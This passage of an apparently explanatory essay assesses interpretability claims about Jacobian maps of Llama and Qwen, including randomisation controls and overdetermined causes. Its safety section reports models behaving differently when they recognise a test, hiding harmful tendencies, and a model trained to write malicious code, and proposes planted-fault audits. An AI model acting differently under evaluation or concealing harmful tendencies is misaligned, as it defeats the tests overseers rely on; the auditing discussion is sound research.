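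The scores for the largest trained model and its randomised versions were similar. The scores were close to chance only when Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in all layers.

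This is another reason to give more weight to "coast" and "highway" than to "bridge" and "bridges" in Golden's lists for the token "bridge". The last two might reflect little more than the word's embedding. Sparse autoencoders are a different method, so the only way to find out is to randomise Llama's or Qwen's weights, keep the trained embeddings and final matrix, and decode the new maps.

A method that passes this test can still give wrong answers. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that no attribution method (one that assigns importance to inputs) meets a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. Other researchers have altered inputs in ways that changed the attributions almost arbitrarily but left the network's output the same. A method could still work for a particular model and question, but showing that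 it does requires evidence about that model, such as the comparisons by Arras and colleagues on Llama and GPT-2.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit equally well. The available data may be too limited to choose between them, in which case a stricter limit on the allowed explanations helps. The network may also contain several mechanisms that each suffice for the behaviour, which calls for more targeted interventions. Golden's maps have the problem of too little data, because the output for one prompt cannot determine the matrices.

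### Llama and Qwen handle meaning differently

Golden compared the decoded output directions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases, such as "Will break" and "The fresh bread smelled", and identified four patterns.

| Pattern | Phrases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| In both models, the strongest direction gives common words that could come next | 21 |
| Llama's weaker directions are more abstract and Qwen's more concrete | 14 |
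| Qwen's weaker directions include related words in other languages | 38 |
| One of Qwen's weaker directions consists mainly of word fragments | 33 |

For "Will break", Llama's second direction includes "confidentiality", "independence" and "promises", while Qwen's includes "ties", "neck" and "dance". For "The broken", Qwen's second direction includes the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden infers that Llama models the abstractions of English more deeply, and that Qwen draws on a conceptual representation shared between languages.

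These conclusions are about how the models handle language in general, so they should hold for new phrases and for changes in wording, but the evidence is much narrower. Golden lists the phrases in each category but gives no rule for assigning them and reports no independent judges. The categories overlap, and eight of the 14 phrases that show a contrast in abstraction are also among the 21 that show a shared pattern. Three phrases that illustrate the shared pattern ("Should have known", "To complete" and "The final result") are missing from the list of 21. The counts are therefore best read as rough impressions.

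Some of the contrasts are also less clear than the one for "Will break". For "To complete", the words are "projects" and "tasks" in Llama and "orders" and "assignment" in Qwen, and neither pair seems more abstract. Golden also doesn't report how often Qwen's words were more abstract. If they were in five phrases, the split would be 14 to 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

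The multilingual pattern is easier to see, but it has several possible explanations. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, so decoding a direction in Qwen is more likely to produce Chinese words than decoding a similar one in Llama. Words with the same meaning may also have similar vectors in the final matrix. A direction that gives "smell" a high score would then also give the Chinese word for smell a high score, whether or not the model used Chinese to process the sentence.

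A better comparison would decode both models using only the English words they share, then have judges rate the words for abstractness without knowing which model each list came from. The analyst could also test whether Llama assigns more probability than Qwen to abstract continuations of "Will break", and whether removing the relevant direction reduces the difference. For the multilingual claim, the analyst could check whether changing a direction taken from an English phrase has the expected effect on the Chinese translation. Golden tentatively attributes the differences between the models to training data, but even these tests would not establish that, since the two models also differ in size and design.

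### A token or component did not matter

A small contribution in a map is not enough to show that a word was irrelevant, meaning that the output would have stayed much the same without it. That claim needs to hold for several replacements of the word, with the rest of the model running freely, because a word such as "National" in the prompt about the Digital Analytics Group may mainly affect where the model attends. A small contribution can also be the sum of large ones that cancel out, if a token raises a word's score by one route through the network and lowers it by another.

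Experiments that remove one component at a time have a different weakness. They can miss the causes of an overdetermined effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle on its own, so an analyst who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

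The same thing could happen in a network if two neurons feed into a unit whose output has an upper limit. Suppose the unit computes $\min(a_1 + a_2,\ 1)$ and both inputs are 1. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if either input is removed. The ordinary derivative with respect to each input is zero. Golden freezes the multiplier for activation gates. Doing the same here fixes the multiplier at 0.5, since the sum is 2 and the output is 1, so each input contributes 0.5. The frozen map thus identifies both causes, which removing them one at a time does not, but it wrongly predicts that removing one would halve the output.

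A related case is preemption, where a backup cause would have acted if the first had not, like a second gunman ready to fire if the first does not. Language models contain backup attention heads. A frozen map may correctly show that an idle backup head contributed little to this output, but the analyst cannot infer that removing both the main head and its backup would have the same effect as removing only the main head.

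It is uncertain how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that when several causes act in a network, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes causal overdetermination as prevalent, but it includes cases where other components compensate for a removed one, which Mueller classes as preemption.

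Mueller also warns against joining separate causal links into a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder saved the hiker, who would have survived without it. Similarly, an analyst might find that "bridge" strengthens a "highway" direction in one layer, and that this direction raises the score of "only" in a later one. It does not follow that "bridge" raises the score of "only", because the word may also lower that score by another route.

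However, requiring every component to affect the final output can hide important steps. In Pythia 70M, previous research had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but not what activates it. Mueller traced the causes of that feature instead of the causes of the output. This revealed earlier features that detect individual numbers, followed by features that detect lists of numbers and then features that detect increasing sequences.

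To support a claim that something did not matter, Mueller's recommendations suggest removing components singly and in combination, and activating them on prompts where they are normally inactive. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so an analyst could start by removing the component with the largest contribution and checking whether others become more important.

### The model will behave safely on unseen prompts

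Golden does not claim that the maps can show a model to be safe, though that is a natural hope for any method that reveals a model's workings. Of all the claims, this one covers the widest range of prompts, because it depends on how the model would behave on prompts that nobody has tried, including ones designed to make it misbehave. A map computed for one prompt does not show how the model would behave on those others.

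Examining more prompts provides only limited assurance. If an analyst computed maps for 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and found no dangerous behaviour, the true rate of such behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the maps would make any dangerous behaviour obvious. At that rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce up to about 3,000 dangerous responses daily. The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, which is false if users are looking for weaknesses.

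Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that researchers using the Jacobian lens sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside a model during safety evaluations. When they removed these representations, previously hidden harmful tendencies could appear. They also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

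The lens suits this purpose better than a detached Jacobian because it uses the same matrix for every prompt, so researchers can test a warning sign on prompts they didn't use to find it. But its developers describe it as approximate and incomplete, and a concept that takes several tokens to express may not appear.

Golden's maps could be tested on models in which researchers have planted a hidden fault. One group of analysts would look for the fault with the maps and another without them. If the first group found it more often, that group would then have to write a rule based on what it learned and use the rule to predict which new prompts trigger the fault. Success would support a claim about that kind of fault, but it would not guarantee that the model has no other faults.

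### Support and missing tests for each claim

| Claim | Support so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a sum of contributions from the tokens | Exact reconstruction, with attention, gates and denominators held fixed | Token replacements with the model running freely; contributions under other choices of frozen factors |
| Models work in very low-dimensional subspaces | Average stable ranks of 1.01 and 1.06 for the first token over 100 phrases | Untrained networks; other frozen factors; reconstruction from a few directions; directions shared across prompts |
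| Singular vectors reveal concepts | Related words in later layers for the Marin prompt; pilot results on steering | Blind matching of words to prompts; randomised weights; removing or swapping the decoded directions |
| Llama and Qwen handle meaning differently | Patterns in 14 to 38 of 100 short phrases, with no stated procedure for judging them | Blind ratings with a shared vocabulary; counts of opposite cases; predictions about behaviour |
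| A token or component did not matter | A small contribution shows only a small net effect through the frozen map | Removal singly and in combination, with attention free to change |
| The model will behave safely on unseen prompts | None from the maps, and Golden does not claim it | Finding planted faults and predicting what triggers them on new and adversarial prompts |
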